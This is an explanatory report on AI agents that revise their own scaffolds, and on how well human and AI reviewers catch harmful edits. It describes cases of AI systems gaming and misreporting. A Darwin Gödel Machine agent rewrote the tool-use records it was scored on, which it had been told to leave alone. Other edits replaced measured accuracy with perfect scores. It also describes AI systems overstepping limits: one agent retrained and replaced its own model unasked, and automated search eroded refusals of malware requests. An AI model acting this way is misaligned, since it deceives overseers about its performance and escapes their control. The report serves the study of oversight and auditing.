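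In one experiment, an automated search revised an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps in which it calls the model. The search started from a single step that wrote an answer and ran for 20 rounds, selecting for success on programming exercises. The winning workflow generated three answers independently and then combined them or picked the best. It looks harmless to someone reading it, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. When the researchers examined the runs, they found that the final step favoured the most detailed answer, which for a request to write malware was often the most dangerous one. The search had scored only programming success, so its records would not have shown the change.

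Simple countermeasures recovered part of the loss. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the tests with misleading histories, the same instruction reduced unsafe behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4%. A safety reminder in the last step of the workflow lowered the rate of successful attacks only from 83.1% to 77.5%. Newer models may resist better than those in this study, which date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers found each of these changes by testing for harmful behaviour that the agent's normal work would not have revealed. Operators who run such tests also need to check that they are still testing the same model. In the security company Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), an agent with a routine maintenance task retrained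 and replaced the model it ran on without being told to.

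## Can human review keep up with the changes?

Software teams try to catch bad changes before they take effect by having a second person read each one. The author submits a pull request, which contains the edited lines and usually a message explaining them, and a reviewer approves it or asks for corrections. An operator who keeps a scaffold's files in version control can have changes to them reviewed the same way. Review would miss an agent's memory notes, but it could cover the policy, the tool descriptions, the hooks and the system prompt.

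### What a reviewer has to judge

Suppose a reviewer at the refund shop receives two one-line edits. The first raises the limit in the hook from $100 to $200. The reviewer can work out that the hook will now let through every refund between those amounts, whichever model the shop uses, and can confirm this with one trial order.

The other edit adds "Keep replies short" to the system prompt. The reviewer has to judge what the agent will leave out to make its replies shorter, and when, but the edited line doesn't show either. The agent might stop asking customers whether they signed for the parcel, but perhaps only in one conversation out of thirty, only with the current model, or only because another line tells it to open with an apology.

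Tests can settle the matter, but they take many runs because the agent's behaviour varies. Suppose the agent handles 90% of test complaints correctly and the new line lowers this to 87%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the shop must try each version on about n complaints:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The formula gives about 1,770 complaints for each version. With only 50, the shop would expect one or two extra failures, a difference that chance alone often produces. Using the same complaints for both versions can reduce the number needed.

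Few projects seem able to run even a small test of this kind. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) collected 1,262 prompt changes from 243 open-source projects, up to August 2024. They tried to run the old and new prompts from 101 projects and found suitable test cases or example inputs in only seven. The model's responses changed as the developers intended in four of these, did not change in two, and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often prompt edits fail, and the models are now old.

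The researchers also confirmed 15 edits that contradicted another part of the same prompt. In one, a developer told the model to write code 150 lines at a time instead of 400, but left a later line asking for "the next 400 lines". A reviewer would have to read beyond the edited line to catch the contradiction, and no compiler would report it.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, some users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

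| Change | In force | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorten waits that made the program seem frozen | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Clear old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Make resumed sessions faster and cheaper | A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn |
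| Add length limits to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Make the new Opus 4.7 model less wordy | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one evaluation |

Anthropic knew from its tests that the new default would slightly lower intelligence and greatly shorten waits for most tasks, and it explained the change to users inside the product. But it misjudged whether users cared more about intelligence or speed, and reading the code more closely would not have helped.

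The second change contained an ordinary programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it took each step. The new code was supposed to remove old reasoning once, when a user came back after a long break. Instead, it kept removing all but the latest block of reasoning for the rest of the session. The agent continued working with less and less of that record, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

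According to Anthropic, this bug got past several human and automated code reviews, three kinds of automated test and the company's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour and involved the interaction of the reasoning feature, the model's API and Claude Code. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer code from the related repositories, the reviewer found the bug using Opus 4.7 but not using Opus 4.6.

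Under the length limits, the model was to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the limits for several weeks and saw no decline in the evaluations it ran. It ran more ablations of the system prompt, with a broader set of evaluations, only after the complaints. One evaluation that the earlier tests had not included showed the 3% drop, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A reviewer would have found no mistake in the wording of the limits.

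Diagnosis was slow partly because the changes affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its staff could not reproduce the problems either. Two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the bug's cause. The length limits went live six days after they fixed the bug.

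Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It will also keep testing the effect of individual lines, and it has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Changes that might make the agent less intelligent will go through a waiting period and reach users gradually, and more staff will use the same version as the public. The company's own CLAUDE.md also includes an instruction to apply model-specific changes only to the intended model, but this is only advisory. The refund shop could copy the gradual release, but it has no broad set of evaluations and no staff who use its agent all day.

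The case is evidence that scaffold changes are hard to review, even for the company that built both the scaffold and the model. Anthropic does not say who or what wrote the three changes. Claude may have written some of them, since it writes most of the company's code, but the case does not show that AI authorship caused the failures.

Prompt changes had caused public trouble before. In February 2025, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without asking for approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review process. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts. In July, Grok posted antisemitic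 messages after an update that was live for about 16 hours. xAI blamed several instructions, including ones to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to be afraid of offending people.

A company can prevent changes like those in February and May by having its software reject any prompt edit that a second person has not approved. That would help less with instructions like those in July, which a reviewer could have taken for a request to sound livelier.

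### How often people explain a prompt change

A reviewer who can't predict an edit's effect can at least ask what it was meant to do. Tafreshipour and colleagues checked the messages of 931 commits that changed a prompt. Only 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts". The other 62, under 7% of the total, gave some detail about the change or its purpose.

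About 60% of the commits that changed a prompt also added a feature. In such a commit, the prompt edit can be a few lines among many lines of code, with a message about the feature. That message may explain the edit indirectly, so the 21.9% probably understates the share of changes whose purpose a reader could work out. The count also left out pull request discussions and relied on a language model to pick out the relevant messages.

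These were mostly prompts that developers had written into their applications before coding agents were common. Self-revising systems may document their changes better, because a model can easily write an explanation for every edit, as the proposers in Meta-Harness and in Xu's experiments did. A reviewer would then have too many explanations to check, and some would be wrong. Much less is known about what happens after someone changes a context file. Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, plan to compare different kinds of change with the quality of the code agents write afterwards, but they have published only the study's design.

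### More changes than people can read

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, but more lines still mean more for reviewers to read. The company reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

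These figures cover all of Anthropic's code, but the situation is similar for Claude Code, which is itself a scaffold. Claude writes roughly 90% of it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), and Anthropic says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. That was probably true of most large programs before AI too, but usually at least one person had understood each part while writing it.

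The Claude Code team has decided to spend less human time on review. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the team's aim as using the least human review time that does not raise reverts (changes later undone) or incidents. By that standard the team is doing well. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that from June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled while the share reverted fell by over 40%. Whether people can safely read less depends on how much a revert rate measures.

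### What a steady revert rate leaves out

The most detailed evidence comes from a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer had about doubled after ten months. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

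The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is fairly good evidence that quality did not collapse. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. That left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer, but the company did not maintain quality by having people read twice as much.

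| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. Written criticism therefore stayed about the same while the amount of code grew. This doesn't prove that reviewers stopped paying attention, because a silent approval can follow a careful reading.

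A revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. Anthropic took between 4 and 34 days to fix each of its three changes. The length limits might have lasted much longer if complaints about the other two changes had not led engineers to run wider tests. If a prompt edit makes an agent slightly worse at one kind of task, users may never report the problem, and the edit will never count as a revert.

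The number of bad changes can also grow while the share of changes reverted stays steady. He and colleagues found that the number of reverts per developer was about 1.4 times as high at the usage level of April 2026, although total output grew faster. They caution that reverts miss many defects and incidents and don't measure how easy the code will be to maintain. The company may also have given AI the safer changes.

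Reverts don't measure understanding, because nobody has a reason to undo a change that works, even if nobody can explain it. The rewritten refund hook, with its unexplained threshold of five orders, could run for years without a revert. Code review used to help people understand changes because the reviewer learned about each change while checking it. An automated reviewer may find just as many bugs as the person it replaces, but one fewer person knows what changed.

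Human review comments have become sparser in open-source AI projects too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, changes with traces of AI use received 36% as many human comments per line as changes in early 2024 had, and other changes received 46% as many. People kept reviewing about 80% of the changes without detected AI use, but commented less on each line. Part of the fall may be because changes got longer while reviewers wrote the usual number of comments on each. The decline was almost as large for changes without detected AI use, so it can't be attributed to AI authorship alone, although AI probably wrote some of that code without leaving a trace.

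Accounts that submitted 300 or more merged changes in a quarter, usually with the help of automation, received far less attention. The share of their changes that got any human review fell from about 50% to below 30%. Among projects that were active throughout, it fell to a median of 40%. An automated search that submitted its edits as pull requests would look more like these accounts than like an ordinary developer.

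Other studies of AI-written code disagree about how closely people check it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Both findings can be true if reviewers work harder on the changes they examine but leave many others unreviewed. If so, how a scaffold's operator and team decide which changes a person will read matters a great deal, and they may think a one-line prompt edit can be skipped.

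### Approving by habit

Many scaffold changes never become pull requests. An agent working on a developer's machine may ask to edit a file or run a command, and the developer clicks to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate could be correct. To test whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

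The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, the decline within a session is consistent with testers losing attention. This is worrying for the review of scaffold edits, because a harmful prompt edit is usually harder to spot than these dangerous commands, which were meant to be obvious.

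Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may reject a good plan because they want something different, but the figure suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands. An operator might therefore get better judgements by asking people to approve a description of a whole change to a scaffold than by asking them to approve each edit separately.

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but keep supervising. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, rising from about 5% of turns to 9%. Watching for trouble and stepping in can work for a mistake that is visible during the session, such as deleting the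 wrong folder, but a new line in a context file may have no visible effect until a later session.

Auto mode may make such edits easier to miss. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an original design in which edits to files inside the project folder skip the automated check, because people can review them afterwards in version control. Context files are often in that folder, so under that design an agent could add a standing instruction for its own later sessions without anyone approving it first, and a person would see the new line only by reading the diff.

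Operators can also hand over that last reading to AI. In November 2026, Anthropic introduced a trial version of Claude Ship, a service in which agents review pull requests, fix problems and can approve changes. The company warns that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities (Kobie, 2026, *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*). In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but the study found no support for the idea that AI review solves the problem of volume. Interviews suggested that developers had turned to AI reviewers because they already had more changes than they could read.

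## Can AI reviewers find the harmful edits?

When a system revises its own scaffold, an AI reviewer has to look for both ordinary bugs and edits that make a new version look better than it is. A search that selects by score tends to keep those edits.

### Higher scores without a better agent

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, measured how much of the gain from automated scaffold search could reflect a better scaffold. They tested three search systems, including Meta-Harness, in 25 combinations of system, model and benchmark. In 21 of these, the score on the search tasks rose by more than chance would explain. For each one, they divided the gain into three parts:

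gain = O + T + G

The new scaffold lost an average of 54% of its gain in score when researchers disabled every benchmark-specific shortcut they had found in it. Giving the original scaffold as much computing per task as the new one used produced an average of 14% of the gain. The remaining 32% is the most that could be general improvement.

The most extreme case came from ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. The search expanded a very small model's scaffold from 66 lines of code to 503, and the success rate on the search tasks reached 100%. But the new scaffold never called the model and instead followed fixed recipes, such as using the microwave to heat things.

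Testing on new tasks does not always expose a shortcut. In 21 of the 35 search questions from a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, the correct answer was the statement that one of the other options was right but a stronger result could be proved. All three search systems learned to pick this statement. The held-out questions had the same pattern, so the gain seemed to carry over. One small model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions where it was the correct answer, but only 22 of the other 71.

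Results were better on software repair, where most of the gain remained after both checks, but two of the five improved scaffolds did worse than the original on held-out tasks. In *Raven* (2026), evolved scaffolds did better on held-out tasks from all seven benchmarks, by up to 15.4 points. Some gains are therefore probably real, but a higher average can hide losses. In *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), all sixteen evolved agents solved some new tasks but failed others that they had solved before.

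With these shortcuts, the score still accurately records how the agent did on the test. A tampering edit is a scaffold change that corrupts how tests are run or how results are measured, selected, recorded or passed on. After such an edit, the score may be inaccurate even for the tasks it came from.

### Why a tampering edit can last

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an early example. The system's builders had noticed that their model sometimes wrote out the results of tools it had never run. They asked the system to evolve agents that did this less, and scored each agent using its records of tool use. After only two modifications, one version got a perfect score by changing the records the score depended on, which it had been told to leave alone, instead of fixing the fault. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* credits the discovery to the system's traceable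 history of every change. But the researchers were already studying this fault, so the episode doesn't show that people would notice a less expected one.

In systems like this, each new version starts as a copy of an older one, so an edit stays until a later edit removes it. A false score can also give a version more descendants. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe a successor, HyperAgents, that chooses which version to develop next using the weight

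w = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

Here a is the version's score, m is the average score of the best three versions, and n is the number of working versions already made from it. If m is 0.6, a version that scores 0.4 gets 0.12 for the first factor. Raising its recorded score to 0.6 would raise that factor to 0.5 and make the system about four times as likely to choose it. An edit that has no effect on the score can also spread if it is in the same version as a useful improvement.

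### Five roles and seven obligations

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, classify each tampering edit by the job of the code it affects and by the obligation it breaches. They distinguish five jobs, which they call functional roles:

- Execution applies, configures, loads or runs a version of the agent.
- Evaluation turns the output into scores or judgements.
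- Selection decides which versions to keep, reject or promote.
- Recording creates or updates the records of versions, results and decisions.
- Propagation supplies versions, records, memory or context to later rounds.

The table gives the seven obligations, with invented breaches from the refund shop.

| Obligation | What must hold | A breach at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion people draw from it | Counting a complaint as resolved because the customer stopped writing |
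| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it represents | Saving a success rate of 100% whatever the tests found |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows its set procedure | Repeating a failed test when the rules allow one attempt |
| Authorisation and access boundaries | Actions stay within what is permitted | Reading the answers to the test complaints |
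| Protected artifact and state integrity | A protected object keeps its required contents | Rewriting the test complaints |
| Provenance and source attribution | A result is linked to the version and run that produced it | Reporting an old version's results as the new version's |
| Required-set completeness | Nothing required is missing when someone judges or hands over results | Leaving some failed cases out of the average |

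In the paper's example, a mostly harmless change includes two lines that replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it. The paper labels the role as "recording" and the obligation as "representational fidelity". An auditor must be able to assign both labels by comparing the code before and after the change, regardless of what the model intended or whether the edit helped the new version.

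### How well AI auditors did

Nobody has reliable labels for the edits in real self-revisions, so Wang, Zhang and Shao planted edits in recorded ones. They took changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, HyperAgents and AFlow, a system that searches for better sequences of model calls. GPT-5.6 Sol then added one to five pairs of edits to each change. Both edits in a pair have the same location and apparent purpose, but only one breaches an obligation. At the shop, for example, the harmful edit might drop complaints that timed out from the success rate, while the harmless one counts them as failures. An auditor therefore can't do well just by flagging every edit to the scoring code or by recognising Sol's style.

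The auditors received the whole change and the original files. In the classification task (1,765 samples), they judged whether particular lines were tampering. In the localisation task (1,801 samples), they had to find the harmful lines themselves. The table shows the results as percentages and the cost of one localisation run at public prices.

| Auditor | Classified correctly | Harmful edits located | Harmless edits wrongly flagged | Cost |
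|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 84.2 | 9.4 | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6 | 74.9 | 6.3 | $8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1 | 79.0 | 6.2 | $93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6 | 86.7 | 9.3 | $244 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6 | 59.8 | 3.2 | $120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0 | 58.7 | 7.4 | $69 |
| fastText, a simple word-based classifier | 56.2 | 31.3 | 9.5 | not given |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0 | 24.8 | 0.2 | $15 |
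| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.7 | 48.2 | 35.2 | $4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained for this task | 53.5 | 83.4 | 81.2 | $4 |
| Random guessing | 49.6 | 7.6 | 8.5 | none |

The best models can recognise many tampering edits. The trained Qwen model located almost as many as Opus 5, but only because it flagged nearly everything.

Sol was better at detecting harmful edits than at explaining what was wrong with them. In the localisation task, it named the right obligation for 61.3% of the harmful edits and the right role for 49.2%. These figures count missed edits as wrong. Among the 86.7% of harmful edits that Sol detected, it named the right obligation for roughly 71% and the right role for 57%. A person who relies on its explanation would often look for the wrong kind of fault.

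Sol also wrote the planted edits, and the other GPT-5.6 models may classify edits as harmful by similar criteria. This probably doesn't explain much of the result, because Opus 5 comes from another company and did about as well. The false-alarm rates are less certain because they cover only the planted harmless edits, which resemble harmful ones by design, and not the rest of the code. People checked the quality of only a sample of the data.

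### How many flags are right?

Luna's false-alarm rate of 6.3% sounds low, but in practice harmless edits may greatly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 5 of every 100 edits are harmful. Luna would find 3.7 of them (5 × 0.749) and wrongly flag 6.0 of the 95 harmless ones (95 × 0.063). Only 3.7 of its 9.7 flags, or about 38%, would be right. In general,

share of flags that are right = pR ÷ [pR + (1 − p)F]

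where p is the share of edits that are harmful, R is the share of harmful edits the auditor finds and F is its false-alarm rate. If 20 edits in 100 were harmful, 75% of Luna's flags would be right. If only one were, 11% would be.

If 5 in every 100 edits were harmful, Sol would find more of them than Gemini 3.7 Flash, but only 33% of its flags would be right. Gemini's flags would be right 87% of the time, but it would miss almost four of the five harmful edits. OpenAI faced this trade-off with its code reviewer, which checks every pull request at the company. It chose to have fewer false alarms and miss somewhat more problems, because people bypass a tool that interrupts them too often. That choice is sensible for ordinary bugs but riskier in a self-revising system, where later versions inherit whatever the reviewer misses.

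Even with many false alarms, the flags would save people a lot of reading. Someone who checked only the ten or so edits Luna flagged could find nearly four of the five harmful ones. The other 90 would contain about one, so the share of unread edits that are harmful would fall from 5% to 1.4%.

### What the audit found in published runs

Wang, Zhang and Shao then had Luna audit the published records of real runs. The records included those of ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspaces and shared settings but does not revise its own scaffold. The last column of the table counts the findings that the final best agents carried from their own and their ancestors' changes.

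| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Ancestry not recorded |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. Every later version in that agent's lineage had inherited them.

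The figures for the Darwin Gödel Machine seem to contradict Sakana AI's report that the builders' own reviews found changes "focused solely on improving coding capabilities". Both accounts could be true, because the audit counts edits as tampering regardless of intent. This includes cases where a model rewrites a log to make it easier to use and accidentally leaves out some failures. The 63.1% therefore doesn't measure deliberate cheating, but it may still be a useful warning, since a wrong record misleads an operator whether or not the error was deliberate.

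False alarms could also explain some of the findings. If an iteration contains k harmless edits and Luna has a 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.937^k. About three such edits per iteration would be enough to produce AFlow's 18.3%, so its runs might contain no tampering at all. It would take about 15 to produce the Darwin Gödel Machine's rate and about 29 to produce ADAS's. This check is rough, because false alarms may not be independent and Luna's error rate on ordinary edits could be higher or lower than on the planted ones. Still, false alarms seem less likely to explain the high rates than AFlow's.

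The same error could affect the inherited findings. If only 38% of Luna's flags were right, HyperAgents' 5.2 would fall to about 2. The researchers checked only a sample of Luna's findings by hand.

The audit also does not show that the published scores were false. It assigns 59% of its findings about HyperAgents to evaluation, but the agents could not edit the program that scored them, so those findings must concern other code that measures or judges, perhaps the performance trackers that the agents built. A faulty tracker could still mislead the model that writes the next version.

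The most useful comparison missing from the audit is with scaffold changes written by engineers, whose logs and tests also contain mistakes. If Luna flagged half of those changes too, the results would be stronger evidence about the auditor, or about software in general, than about self-revision.

### When one model writes and another approves

Some teams already rely mainly on AI reviewers. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes a project in which Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents and keeps revising until they all approve. People may review a change but don't have to.

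An AI reviewer's verdict can depend on how it receives the change. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to judge code and other actions. The models were often more lenient when the work appeared as their own earlier output in the same conversation than when it appeared in a new one. In one test of software repairs, a model had a 99% chance of rating a working repair above a broken one in a new conversation, but an 89% chance when it judged its code in the same response that contained the code. In another test, the bias made models five times as likely to approve insecure code. Simply telling a model that it had written the work did not have this effect.

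The bias was weaker when another model or a person had written the work. A benchmark of fixed examples can therefore make a reviewer look more reliable than it will be when it checks its own work. The tampering benchmark uses fixed examples, so Sol's results measure how well it audits as a separate reviewer, not how well it would check an edit it had just made.

A fresh conversation or a second model should help, but different models' mistakes are not fully independent. If they were, two auditors that each miss 25% of harmful edits would both miss only about 6% of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes. A model acting as judge marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answer, and it tended to overrate weaker models, especially those from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines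 AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. Both studies used older models and questions with known answers, so they don't show how often today's reviewers would miss the same harmful edit.

An AI reviewer's approval means that a model found no breach it recognised. The operator still can't tell from the approval how the edit will change the agent's behaviour, because an edit can make the agent worse even when everything is recorded and measured honestly. The refund tool's new description, for instance, breaches none of the seven obligations.

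The auditor also depends on people to tell it what the obligations are. If a later edit raises the shop's refund limit to $300, an auditor that sees only the code can't tell that the edit needed the finance director's consent, because the comment that mentioned the director is gone. Someone at the shop has to remember the requirement and write it down where the auditor will read it.

People who read only the flagged edits will also get a skewed picture of their agent. They will know about the ten edits in a hundred that looked suspicious, most of them harmless, but very little about the other 90, which determine most of how the agent now works.

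## Which designs keep a self-revised scaffold understandable?

An operator can't read every edit, and AI reviewers miss some harmful ones, so another option is to restrict what a model may change and how a change takes effect. Researchers have built several of these restrictions into self-revising systems, mostly to prevent cheating, overfitting and rising costs. They measured scores and token use but did not test whether people understood the resulting scaffolds, so the evidence about understanding is indirect.

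### A layer the agent cannot edit

The most basic restriction prevents the model from changing some of the software. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, this fixed layer should contain the tests and grading scripts, the agent's permissions, and the logs. The operating system can make these files read-only, and a revised scaffold should never be able to give itself more access than the previous version had.

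A fixed layer mainly helps operators know which version of the scaffold ran, because it can protect the log from changes by the agent. The paper cites an audit in which commercial coding agents could change or delete their own logs. Tests of what each part does are also more trustworthy when the model can't rewrite the grader. A fixed layer doesn't help explain why the agent made an edit.

Read-only storage blocks direct tampering, but an edit can still exploit a weakness in the grader. In one *HarnessX* run on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, an edit raised the success rate from 74.8% to 79.6%. The execution traces later showed, as the score alone could not, that some of the newly solved tasks had passed because the answer's format suited the grader, although the agent had not looked up the information.

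People have to maintain the fixed layer, and any fault in it stays until a person repairs it. Memory is hard to protect this way because the agent has to write to it. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* recommends treating saved notes as untrusted and recording where each one came from. The record helps an operator investigate a bad note, but the agent may already have acted on it.

### A record of what each edit should do

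*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AHE, a system that combines a fixed layer with a record of every edit. AHE stores the system prompt, tools, memory, middleware (code that runs between the steps of the agent's loop) and other parts of the scaffold in separate files. The proposer can edit these files but not the grader, the logging program or the model's settings. It also may not delete the rules in the original system prompt.

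The proposer saves each edit as a separate commit and records which tasks failed, the suspected cause, how the edit should help, which tasks it should fix and which it might break. After the next round of runs, the system compares these predictions with the tasks that changed between failure and success, and restores the old files if an edit did not work. An operator can therefore look up why the proposer made an edit and what happened after it.

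In one task, the agent had to rebuild a database from a damaged log. In a failed run, it invented the missing rows and checked only that the row count was right. The analysis grouped this with other cases in which an agent had relied on an easy check instead of the one the grader would use. The proposer responded with eight new rules, and the researchers link four of them to steps in a later successful run. But the original scaffold had already succeeded in one of its two attempts, so this example doesn't prove that the rules helped.

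In ten rounds over about 32 hours, AHE raised GPT-5.4's success rate on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex reached 71.9%. Lin and colleagues then added each revised part to the starting scaffold separately.

| Revised part added to the starting scaffold | What it contained | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | One tool for running commands | 69.7% |
| Memory | 12 lessons from earlier failures | 75.3% |
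| Tools | A 1,364-line command tool that shows hints from nearby files | 73.0% |
| Middleware | A check before the agent finishes | 71.9% |
| System prompt | 79 lines of general rules | 67.4% |
| All four | | 77.0% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that facts and mechanisms carry over between tasks better than general advice does. The system prompt's drop of 2.3 points is only about two tasks, so chance could explain it. Text can still be useful, since the memory that helped most was text. The awkward finding for an operator is that one of the useful parts was a very long program, while the short, readable list of rules did not help.

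The researchers also argue that the parts interfere with one another, but the overall scores are weak evidence for this. The separate gains from the three helpful parts add up to 11.1 points, while the full scaffold gained only 7.3, but the full scaffold also included the harmful prompt. Counting the prompt's effect lowers the sum to 8.8 points, which leaves a gap of little more than one task. The evidence is a little stronger on the 30 hardest tasks, where memory alone reached 63.3% and all four parts together reached 53.3%.

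The total gain is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Lin and colleagues chose the best version using the same 89 tasks, and in the first round another agent had searched the web for techniques that worked on this benchmark. Wang and colleagues used AHE when they compared scaffold search with retries. The average gain disappeared when they switched off web search and used new tasks for the final test. When Lin and colleagues tested the revised scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, it solved 75.6% of tasks, against 75.2% for the original, but used 12% fewer tokens.

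When the proposer recorded that an edit would fix a task, it was right 33.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. It predicted only 11.1% of the tasks that got worse, compared with 5.4% for random guesses. Some of those tasks probably failed by chance, which no proposer could have predicted. Still, an operator who relies on AHE's list of risks will miss most of the damage. The record preserves the reasons for edits well, but an operator still needs tests to find the edits' other effects.

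### One module at a time

AHE can change several parts in one round, which makes it hard to tell which edit caused a result. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* compares unrestricted rewriting with a method that changes one module at a time. The starting scaffold had 142 lines in four files, which handled the conversation history, the agent's loop, its actions, and the check before it finishes. A new module could enter the scaffold only if it did not lower the score on a separate set of validation tasks, its new lines ran, and the agent averaged under 110,000 tokens per task.

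The researchers used bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, with 12 for development, eight for validation and 40 for the final test. They used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the agent during the search and later ran the finished scaffolds with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon.

| Method | Solved by Flash, of 40 | Tokens per task with Flash | Solved by Argon, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 2 | 114,800 | 4 |
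| New prompt rules only | 1 | 60,500 | 6 |
| Unrestricted rewrite | 17 | 451,600 | 12 |
| One module at a time, with tests | 16 | 46,700 | 15 |

According to the abstract, the restricted method outperformed full rewrites, but with Flash it solved one task fewer. The differences in tasks solved are small enough to be due to chance. The restricted method's clear advantage is that it used about a tenth of the tokens.

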